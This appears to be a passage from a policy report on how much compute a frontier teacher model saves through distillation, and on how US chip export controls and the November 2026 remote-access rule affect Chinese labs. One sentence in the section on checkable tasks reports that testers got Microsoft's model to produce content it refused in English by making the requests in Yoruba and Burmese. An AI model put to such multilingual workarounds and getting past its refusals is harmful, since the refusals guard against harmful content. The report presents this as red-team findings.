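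### Passing gains from one model to the next

A lab also needs to transfer what one model has learned to the next. In self-distillation, the lab trains a model on outputs or scores from earlier or specialized versions of that model. DeepSeek and Microsoft AI did this with finished reasoning traces, so that a new model doesn't have to relearn everything by trial and error.

A model can learn from examples it produced itself. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) had Qwen3-14B solve block-stacking puzzles with its reasoning mode on, kept 24 plans that an independent program had verified, and used them to train the same model to answer without reasoning at length. Answering that way, the model solved 1 of 80 new puzzles before training and 57 afterwards. The original model solved 30 with its reasoning mode on. In eight repetitions with different random seeds, the trained model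 solved between 45 and 70.

Salas found no reliable benefit from having the verifier choose the plans instead of the model. But in 13 of the 24 cases the choice was limited to one plan, so the two training sets overlapped heavily. The experiment also had only one round of training, and checking is more useful over repeated rounds, where errors can build up.

A newer form, on-policy self-distillation, gives the model a score for every token. One copy attempts the problem x. Another copy, which has also seen a hint h, serves as the teacher. At each token, the procedure compares the probabilities

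π(v | x, y) for the student and π(v | x, h, y) for the teacher

where y is what the student has written so far and v is a possible next token. The student can therefore learn even when every attempt fails. Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *H²SD*, used this comparison to correct failed attempts and to adjust the credit for each token in successful ones. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they reached an average of 50.1% on puzzles and mathematics, against 36.6% for GRPO. Nearly all the advantage came from the puzzles, since the mathematics scores were 69.9% and 69.2%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 wrote the hints, so the method as tested still relied on another developer's model. A lab could use its own verified solutions as hints, but only for problems that it has already managed to solve.

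### Has self-generated data replaced teacher data?

Models have supplied their own worked solutions as training data at large scale, as in the training of R1 and MAI-Thinking-1. DeepSeek and Microsoft AI had automatic checks for most of these solutions.

Inventing problems from nothing has worked only in small experiments. The self-play studies described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used fewer than 10 billion, though labs may be running larger experiments without publishing them. The evidence on scaling is mixed. In *Absolute Zero*, larger models gained more, and in *R-Zero*, their performance began to decline later. But the gain from document-based questions was smaller on Qwen3-8B (5.7 points) than on Qwen3-4B (9.1 points), perhaps because the larger model had less left to learn from them.

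Large developers have described a compromise in which models turn human material into checkable tasks, as in Microsoft's use of textbooks and GitHub projects. Results from documents and real software suggest this approach is sound and more than a stopgap, because outside material supplies the variety that closed loops lose. A rival without a teacher could therefore already produce its own worked solutions, but it would still depend on human writing and code for most of its problems.

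## How much compute does a teacher save?

A lab without a frontier teacher may need more compute to reach the same level. How much more depends partly on what the teacher would have provided. A lab with a teacher can fine-tune its model on text the teacher wrote. If it can also read the teacher's token probabilities, it can use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the attempts and the teacher scores every token.

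### Experiments on small models

In the best-known comparison, DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B by RLVR alone and another by distillation from R1. The RLVR copy solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME, and the distilled copy solved 72.6%. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the distilled copy also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench, but by only 7 on GPQA Diamond and 3 on MATH-500.

DeepSeek compared scores, not compute, so the test doesn't show how much compute a teacher saves. A model of this size can also score higher than 72.6%. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B first on traces from one of its older models and then with reinforcement learning, and the result solved 83.8%, though it started from a newer and better base model.

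The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a ratio. Alibaba's researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on text from larger Qwen models and continued training it on mathematics and coding problems in two ways.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teachers' text | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
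| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation took a tenth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning did and scored higher on every test. However, both versions had started by imitating a teacher, so the table does not show how much compute training without a teacher would take. The costs are also small. At $2 per GPU hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, reinforcement learning would have cost about $36,000 and distillation $3,600.

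In October 2025, the American company Thinking Machines published *On-Policy Distillation*, which repeated the distillation half of this experiment. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on answers that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had written to 400,000 prompts, and the model reached 60% on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 updates.

The researchers estimated how much compute the same ten-point gain would have taken by fine-tuning on more of the teacher's text. Scores had been rising with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so reaching 70% would have taken about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation used about a ninth of the compute this fine-tuning would have needed if the text already existed, and about a thirtieth if the lab also had to run the teacher to write it.

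By one estimate, reinforcement learning takes roughly as much compute as fine-tuning on 2 million prompts. If that is right, a teacher's text saves almost no compute at this stage. The estimate is loose, because nobody ran that fine-tuning and the figure for reinforcement learning came from Alibaba's GPU hours. But the logarithmic trend supports the same conclusion, because imitation takes more compute for each point gained as the student improves. The first 400,000 prompts took the model to 60%, and the next ten points would have needed another 1.6 million.

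### Comparisons at equal budgets

More recent experiments have found smaller savings. In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) trained two small Qwen3 base models on the same 17,000 problems, making two passes with each method. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, answering without long reasoning. REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, compares each attempt with the whole batch, so it needs only one attempt per problem. The scores are averages over MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

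| Training | Attempts per problem | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.5% | 21.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 1 | 27.5% | 34.6% |
| GRPO | 8 | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| GRPO with guidance from the teacher | 8 | 29.9% | 37.6% |

With one attempt per problem, the teacher added only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. GRPO without a teacher did as well or better with eight times as many attempts. So in this experiment the teacher cut the number of attempts needed by at most a factor of eight, and compute by somewhat less, because it also had to read every attempt. Alibaba and Thinking Machines found larger savings, perhaps because their students had already learned to imitate a teacher's text and so wrote attempts that a teacher could usefully score.

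*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a wider gap. Its variant of on-policy distillation took a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 10% to more than 41% on the 2024 AIME within 150 updates. GRPO reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. But an update can take far more compute under one method than another, so a lead in updates isn't necessarily a saving in compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) argues for comparing methods at equal GPU time or equal numbers of generated tokens, including those in attempts discarded during training.

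On-policy distillation can also fail. In the same experiments on reverse distillation, the ordinary version collapsed midway through training on a logic puzzle and never regained the teacher's level. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, identified one reason a good teacher can mislead a student. The teacher prefers steps that it could complete itself, even if the student can't.

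Moving a student closer to its teacher can make it solve fewer problems. Suppose a student uses method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time, and succeeds in half of its attempts with A but only a tenth of those with B. It solves 34% of problems. If a teacher that is good at B moves the student to an even split, the student solves only 30%. Xu and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the teacher tends to favor steps from which the student does worse. When they gave more weight to the teacher's corrections that agreed with the final result of the attempt, average accuracy rose by 3.5 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

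### Counting bits

Information theory offers an explanation for why a teacher saves compute. In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared what a model can learn from a pass-or-fail reward with what it can learn from being given the answer. If the model succeeds with probability p, the reward carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Seeing the correct answer, which Patel takes to be a single token for simplicity, carries −log₂ p bits.

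| Success rate | Bits from a reward, at most | Bits from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

At a success rate of 1%, a lab needs at least 12 attempts to obtain one bit of information from rewards, and each attempt may take tens of thousands of tokens. With a teacher's reasoning trace, a model can learn from every token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, that a model learns about 3 bits from each token of ordinary text during most of pretraining. At that rate, a trace of 10,000 tokens would supply about 30,000 bits, while the reward for an attempt of the same length supplies at most one.

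On-policy distillation provides a similarly dense signal. If the student has just written token x, the score for that token is

log π_T(x) − log π_S(x)

where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave it. A token that the student rated at 40% and the teacher at 2% scores about −3.0, so training makes it less likely. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher's lowest scores fell on the words that began the wrong line of thought. The wrong answer at the end lost almost nothing, because it followed from what came before. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalized every token equally.

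But the savings researchers have measured are far smaller than 30,000-fold. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) proposes that most of the bits in text have little to do with solving the task, because they teach the model which word comes next, even when the choice of word makes no difference to the result. A reward supplies very few bits, but all of them concern success at the task. Millidge calls the argument speculative, but unlike a simple count of bits, it accounts for how reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model within ten updates.

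Patel and Millidge agree that reinforcement learning works only once a model succeeds reasonably often. A teacher should therefore save the most compute on tasks the student almost never solves, and much less on those it already solves half the time.

### What a closed teacher can offer

The largest savings come from on-policy distillation, which requires the teacher's token probabilities, and closed services rarely expose these. The method also usually requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens. All the on-policy distillation experiments above used teachers and students from the Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download. A rival that loses access to Claude or GPT therefore does not lose a ninefold or thirtyfold saving, because those services never made it available.

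The rival loses the teacher's text, but that text is less useful than it was in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's experiments. The student models in those experiments imitated complete reasoning traces, which frontier companies usually hide. A rival can also have a closed model grade its attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. A grade for a whole attempt is much less informative than a score for every token, though it may be the only signal available when no program can check the work.

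### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) is the best-known estimate of the overall saving. It concludes that training on a stronger model's outputs may let a lab reach similar capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Epoch AI calls this a weak guess. Unlike the GPU-hour comparisons, the estimate covers the compute needed to build a model of a given ability, including pretraining.

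DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. To match their scores without distillation, a developer would need several times more pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and hundreds of times more, if not higher, on MATH. The saving therefore seems to depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse in general. Smaller students also score lower, with results on the 2024 AIME falling from 72.6% at 32 billion parameters to 28.9% at 1.5 billion.

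DeepSeek fine-tuned the students only on R1's text, although Epoch AI states that this distillation used R1's token probabilities. This makes the evidence more relevant to closed services, which usually provide text without full token probabilities. However, the text included R1's full reasoning traces, which closed services often hide.

Olmo 3 also outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with about a sixth of the pretraining compute. The Allen Institute's recipe included other improvements besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the reduction due to distillation.

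The last comes from OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the parameter counts are guesses, and the small models do much worse on some tests, especially those that require recalling facts. OpenAI also had full access to its teacher, which no rival has.

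These examples measure different things: pretraining compute at a given score, training tokens and parameters. None compares a model distilled from a closed service with the same model trained by reinforcement learning. Most of their weaknesses make the saving look larger than it would be for a rival that sees only final answers, so the "several-fold" estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. It could still be too low for abilities that are hard to learn from automatic checks, and Epoch AI's evidence hardly covers those.

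### The first strong model and the later ones

A stronger objection to treating these ratios as the extra compute a lab needs without a frontier teacher is that the lab can train one large model with reinforcement learning and then use it to teach its smaller ones. Alibaba built Qwen3 this way. The reasoning training of its 235-billion-parameter flagship began with traces from QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own older and much smaller model. Reinforcement learning then raised the flagship's score on the 2024 AIME from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 updates, using only 3,995 problems. Alibaba then distilled the two largest Qwen3 models into six smaller ones, using about a tenth of the GPU hours that the full training process would have taken for each.

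A lab holds its own teacher's weights, so it can use the token-level scoring that closed services don't offer. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of technical reports, describes the practice as routine. The developers of DeepSeek-V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used reinforcement learning to train separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them all into one model. The experts are usually the same size as the student. Z.AI used an earlier checkpoint of GLM-5 to restore skills the model had lost in later training. These reports show that the method works with an in-house teacher, but they don't rule out that the experts benefited from Claude or GPT, since US agencies or Anthropic have accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.AI of also distilling American models.

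Researchers at Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the first model's performance in fewer than 10 updates, with 50 to 100 times less compute. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, which a student can then learn without repeating the search.

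A lab therefore needs the search mainly for its strongest model. Suppose it makes six small models, each requiring as many GPU hours to train as Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning would take about 107,500 GPU hours in total, while distillation from the lab's own flagship would take about 10,800. Distillation controls don't reduce that saving. They can only raise the cost of building the flagship and so delay the smaller models that learn from it.

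That cost was modest for R1. DeepSeek reports 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for preparing the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself, or $294,000 in total at its assumed rental price. A teacher that replaced nine tenths of this work would have saved about $265,000. These figures exclude pretraining, trial runs on a smaller model and DeepSeek's failed experiments. A later developer can avoid some of those failures by reading about them, with or without a teacher.

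Reinforcement learning runs have since grown much larger, so the same percentage cut would now save far more compute. Microsoft's largest job for MAI-Thinking-1 ran on 4,864 chips. That many chips would complete R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours in 21 hours, or less because Microsoft's chips are faster.

A lab can distill each flagship into its next base model, so it needs new reinforcement learning mainly to improve on that flagship. A frontier teacher could shorten this training by providing solutions that none of the lab's own models can yet find. Nobody has published a comparison of a flagship's training with and without a frontier teacher, and the students in the experiments above were all much smaller than a flagship.

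## What do chip controls add to the cost of working without a teacher?

A lab without a frontier teacher has to find more of its good solutions through its own trial and error, which takes chips. US export controls already limited the advanced chips a Chinese lab could buy, and since November 2026 they have also limited what it can rent abroad. How much these limits hurt the lab depends on which parts of its work need the restricted chips.

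### Where the compute goes

Developers building a reasoning model without a teacher need compute to train the base model, generate rollouts, update the weights, and run experiments that are never released. The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1 covers little beyond the rollouts and updates. Most of it was spent on R1-Zero, which took 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips.

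Training DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, took 2.788 million H800 hours, according to a passage from the company's paper quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). That is 19 times the chip time of the R1 stage, and about $5.6 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. R1's famous low cost therefore covers only 5% of the chip time for the two stages together.

Neither figure includes experiments, which can take almost as much compute as training the final model. Microsoft trained two large models only to compare data mixtures. Together they took roughly 5.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, nearly four fifths of the number it later used to train MAI-Thinking-1's base model. Epoch AI reports that experiments account for most of AI companies' compute spending, and that MiniMax and Z.AI also spend much more on them than on final training runs. These two companies evidently still need experiments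 even though they can read about other labs' discoveries.

Reinforcement learning has also become a larger part of the cost of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's run used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining its base model, V3. The paper also cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. A run ten times the size of R1-Zero's would have used more than a third as much compute as pretraining V3.

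### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it regularly on 1,000 problems they had held back. Its success rate R rose with the training compute C along an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the team's recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2 in one set of runs. The table shows what that value implies.

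| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 40 | 99.9% |

The effect of a tenfold shortage of compute therefore depends on how much compute the lab still has. A lab with only C_mid gets half of the gain, while a competitor with ten times as much gets nearly all of it. If the first lab instead has four times C_mid, it loses only 6% of the gain.

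The richer lab can use its extra compute to raise the ceiling on performance, though. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Larger batches also raised it. A bigger base model helped most clearly. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A lab short of chips is therefore worse off if it chooses a smaller base model and tries to compensate with longer reinforcement learning.

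The study by Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including 100,000 for its largest run. The team fitted a curve to the first half of that run and predicted the second half closely. Methods that lead in short runs sometimes fall behind in long ones, and a lab with few chips can use a fitted curve to spot them early. It can also use some of the findings without repeating the experiments. For example, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the curve's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the team's early recipe. The study tested mostly mathematics, with some code, and left long agentic tasks for later work. Microsoft AI has since reported steady gains over many thousands of steps with MAI-Thinking-1, proportional to the logarithm of the compute, but it did not publish a forecast that others could check.

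### Why weaker chips can generate rollouts

Producing rollouts is inference, in which the model only writes text, as it does when it serves customers. A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token and about 6N to train on it. Shen and colleagues counted the compute for their experiments this way, with 2N operations to write each token, 2N to compare it with a reference model, and 6N for the update. By this count, writing the rollouts takes only a fifth of the operations, or a quarter if the lab drops the reference model.

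Rollouts take a much larger share of the chips' time. During an update, a chip processes thousands of tokens in parallel. During a rollout, the model generates one token at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch the weights and a record of the earlier tokens from memory, which leaves its arithmetic circuits idle much of the time. Attempts that the training procedure discards add to the imbalance because they take generation time without leading to an update. The table assumes that updates run at 40% of the chip's top speed and that the lab uses no reference model.

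| Speed of generation, as a share of the chip's maximum | Chip time spent on rollouts | The same, if half the attempts are discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 57% | 73% |
| 5% | 73% | 84% |

A chip that generates rollouts therefore needs fast memory more than fast arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with earlier US limits, and it has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but almost 20% more memory bandwidth. This makes it good for rollouts even though it is poor for pretraining. Older chips and Chinese-made ones, such as Huawei's Ascend line, can also generate rollouts, which leaves a lab's best chips free for updates and pretraining.

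The chips don't have to be in one place either. In pretraining, they must combine their results at every update, so they need very fast connections. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues ran rollouts and updates on separate groups of chips, and got their best results when the rollout chips could use weights up to eight updates old. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it generated a new batch of rollouts every 16 updates, or about every 18 minutes. Sending all 671 billion parameters to a distant site that often, at one byte each, takes about 5 gigabits per second, which an ordinary link between data centres can easily carry. The text sent back takes up far less bandwidth.

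Mixing chips can make training less stable, because different hardware and software produce slightly different token probabilities for the same model. Khatri and colleagues needed the more precise last layer because of such mismatches, and similar ones made Microsoft's runs collapse, even though each team used only one maker's chips. Generating rollouts on Huawei chips and updating the model on Nvidia chips would probably widen the mismatch, though a lab can reduce the damage by recomputing the probabilities on the training chips.

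Supply is a harder problem. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the compute gap would not narrow much for two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. US controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, the component that matters most for rollouts.

### The remote-access rule

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. In 2009, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau narrowed this exception with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

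The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies its licence requirement to exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips and does not license cloud services directly. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to a "significant volume" of computing power. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so this is not a ban. If a data centre starts such a service after receiving its chips, the owner or operator needs a licence then.

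Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its rating is about 15,800 and the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The limit covers a single data centre or several networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole.

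Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report the shipments. The rule also tightens checks on foreign factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries, which could reduce the supply of Chinese-designed chips.

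The rule has several weak points. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so enforcement will depend on knowing what a customer runs on the chips. A lab might also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. This would be of little use for pretraining but could work for rollouts, unless the bureau treats sites that share a training run as linked. The threshold also doesn't count memory. About 5,000 chips like the H20 would stay below it while offering roughly eight times the memory bandwidth of 750 H100s. The rule also doesn't cover chips already in China.

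The rule may already be making compute cheaper for everyone except the companies it targets. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B300, one of the newest chips, fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19 an hour, while Asian data centres looked for US clients to replace Chinese demand.

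### What fits under the threshold

Suppose a lab rents 750 H100s for 90 days and keeps them at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. They deliver

750 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion active parameters per token, and Microsoft trained its base on about 33.55 trillion tokens, including mid-training. At six operations per active parameter and token, this took

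6 × (3.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.355 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

The rented cluster would take about nine months to train one such base model. The table applies the same assumptions to other jobs. It treats an H800 as equal to an H100 and a GB200 as 2.5 times as fast.

| Job | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| All reinforcement learning and data preparation for R1-Zero and R1 | 8 days |
| ScaleRL's largest run | 2 weeks |
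| Training DeepSeek's V3 | 5 months |
| Training MAI-Thinking-1's base model | 9 months |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | nearly 11 years |

These times are rough. The times for the first three jobs come from recorded GPU-hours, but the other jobs would take 60% longer if the chips averaged only 25% of their top speed. Training with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast, could almost halve the time for the last two. The formula also leaves out some of the work of processing long texts, and the estimate doesn't include time for failed runs.

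Still, the jobs differ by far more than these errors. Below the threshold, a lab that already has a good base model could repeat R1's reinforcement learning many times a year, but it could not pretrain a new base model at a competitive pace or run today's largest reinforcement learning jobs. Microsoft's largest used 4,864 GB300 chips, well over ten times the threshold. The rule therefore adds most to the cost of stronger base models and large experiments, which a lab needs to go beyond R1.

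### Why blocking distillation raises demand for chips

When a Chinese lab distils Claude, Anthropic's servers generate the training data. Export controls don't restrict this because the lab receives only text. If distillation controls stop it, the lab has to generate the data itself, on chips that export controls do restrict. Each policy therefore makes the other more effective. The Business Times reports that delays at Z.AI and Moonshot are due partly to the loss of teacher models and partly to uncertain access to chips.

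The size of this effect depends on how much of the text the lab generates is usable. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million Claude exchanges, which Nathan Lambert estimated at 150 to 400 billion tokens. A model with 35 billion active parameters, running on H100s at 5% of their top speed, would need between 59,000 and 157,000 GPU-hours to generate that much text. Even on restricted hardware, a lab with 750 chips could therefore do it in three to nine days.

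Producing text worth training on takes longer because the lab must discard attempts that aren't good enough. If it can keep only one attempt in ten, the same amount of usable text takes one to three months on those chips. If it can keep one in a hundred, it takes about a year at best. A stronger teacher saves the most time on tasks where the lab's own model rarely succeeds, and the chip shortage also makes replacing the teacher slowest on those tasks. For mathematics and short programming tasks, where current Chinese models often succeed, the extra computing needed should be modest.

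These labs needed chips even when they could use distillation. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, argues that copying outputs cannot fully explain reasoning ability across many environments, and that labs with less compute probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

### How large is the compute gap?

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Other Chinese AI companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, are far larger. In an analysis of data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for those developed elsewhere. If those rates had continued, the gap would have widened by about two thirds every year. By April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap in training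 compute had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had hardly changed.

Reaching the frontier may take less compute than it seemed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. At 40% of top speed, about 32,500 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is 43 times the new threshold, but a large Chinese company with its own data centres could conceivably have that many chips.

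The two claims are compatible. Epoch AI compared companies' total spending on compute, most of which goes on experiments, while Kaplan was describing the training of individual models. He also credited most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research. Anthropic can train a frontier model with relatively little compute partly because it used far more on the experiments that showed how. A Chinese lab that knew the same methods would probably have enough compute for the final run. Without them, it would need either a larger run or many experiments, and a tenfold shortage of compute would make either harder.

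Kaplan's figure is therefore evidence against the idea that chip controls put a frontier-sized training run out of reach, but not against the idea that they slow research. Published work such as ScaleRL reduces the number of experiments a follower has to repeat, but the leading American labs publish few of their training methods. In Epoch AI's example, even a lab that learned a new method on the day of a competitor's release would need another three months to train a model with it.

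Losing a teacher worsens a lab's compute shortage by the same factor that the teacher had reduced the compute it needed. If distillation cut that need to a third, a lab with a tenth of its competitor's compute could work as though it had three tenths, and would fall back to a tenth without the teacher. A lab that saw only the teacher's final answers probably saved less compute, so losing the teacher would set it back less.

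## Which abilities are hard to build where answers cannot be checked?

More chips let a lab generate more attempts, but those help only if the lab can tell good ones from bad. A program can check an answer to a competition problem with very little compute, but grading a market analysis or a piece of advice takes a person or a model with enough judgement. A frontier teacher may therefore be hardest to replace outside mathematics and short programs.

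### How the cost of checking rises

| Kind of work | How a lab can check it | What a frontier teacher can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, short programs | Compare the answer with a key, or run tests | Worked solutions, new problems |
| Long software tasks, tool use | Run the project's tests or inspect the final state of a database, then grade what these miss | Records of every step an agent took, new tasks, grades |
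| Research, professional work | Have an expert or a capable model grade it against written criteria | Finished examples, criteria, grades |
| Writing, conversation, advice | Ask people which answer they prefer, or predict it | Polished answers, comparisons |
| Safe behaviour | Compare answers with a written policy and search for failures | Examples of refusals and of careful help |

The line between tasks that can be checked and tasks that can't is not sharp. Software has tests, but Microsoft AI often found task descriptions as vague as "fix things" while the hidden tests checked for something specific, so it had an agent rewrite the descriptions. For safe behaviour, a check can find failures but can't rule them out. Outside testers made requests in Yoruba, Burmese and other languages and obtained content that Microsoft's model reliably refused to produce in English.

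In mathematics, a teacher's examples mostly save time, because the lab can recognize a correct solution once its own model finds one. In less checkable work, the model may produce good attempts that the lab fails to recognize. Suppose one attempt in five is good, and a weak judge accepts 90% of the good ones but also 30% of the bad ones. Only 43% of the accepted attempts are then good. If the judge accepted the same share of good attempts but only 1% of the bad ones, that figure would be 96%. In this case, a better grader improves the training data more than extra attempts would. CNAS suggests that the effect of using a frontier model as grader probably differs a great deal between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million.

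### What the distillers asked for

Anthropic said all three campaigns it reported in February targeted Claude's most distinctive strengths, which it listed as agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. MiniMax and Moonshot, which concentrated on these skills, accounted for about 99% of the exchanges. DeepSeek's small share included grading against written criteria. Anthropic also gave an approximate version of a common prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights with complete reasoning, and no simple program could mark the result.

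Labs may have chosen these targets because they turn to a teacher where they cannot check answers. They may equally have chosen them because they want abilities that sell, since companies pay for coding assistants and office agents. The lack of a check alone would not explain why coding dominated, because tests make it one of the easier kinds of long work to check. It better explains the interest in grading, which helps train a model but is not what most customers want. It also better explains the interest in legal work, creative writing and coaching, which US agencies listed among DeepSeek's targets in September.

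Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, doubted that the grading mattered much. He thought DeepSeek was probably experimenting, and that it had spread its access over too many accounts to be feeding a live reinforcement learning run. He also suggested that labs were interested in agentic work simply because no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at it, an advantage he expected to shrink within months. The targets are therefore good evidence of where Chinese labs found a teacher useful, but weak evidence that they had no alternative.

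### Does training on mathematics carry over?

A lab could avoid much of the grading problem if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also improved other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, either by reinforcement learning (GRPO) or by imitating correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. Both methods greatly improved its mathematics, but the results show that imitating a teacher on one subject can damage abilities that reinforcement learning leaves intact. On four tests that need little reasoning, GRPO raised the average from 45.7% to 53.2%, while imitation lowered it to 21.1%. Programming scores rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with GRPO and fell to 21.9% with imitation.

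However, all four tests that need little reasoning have answers that a program can check. More than half the gain came from one of them, in which the model answers questions about a passage as part of a conversation. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%. The experiment doesn't show whether the model became better at writing or giving advice.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended answers directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base several times with the same algorithm and the same number of prompts (5,000), changing only which prompts they used and where the reward came from. Some runs used an answer check and others a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The last two columns of the table show how often a judge model chose the trained model's answers over a fixed competitor's.

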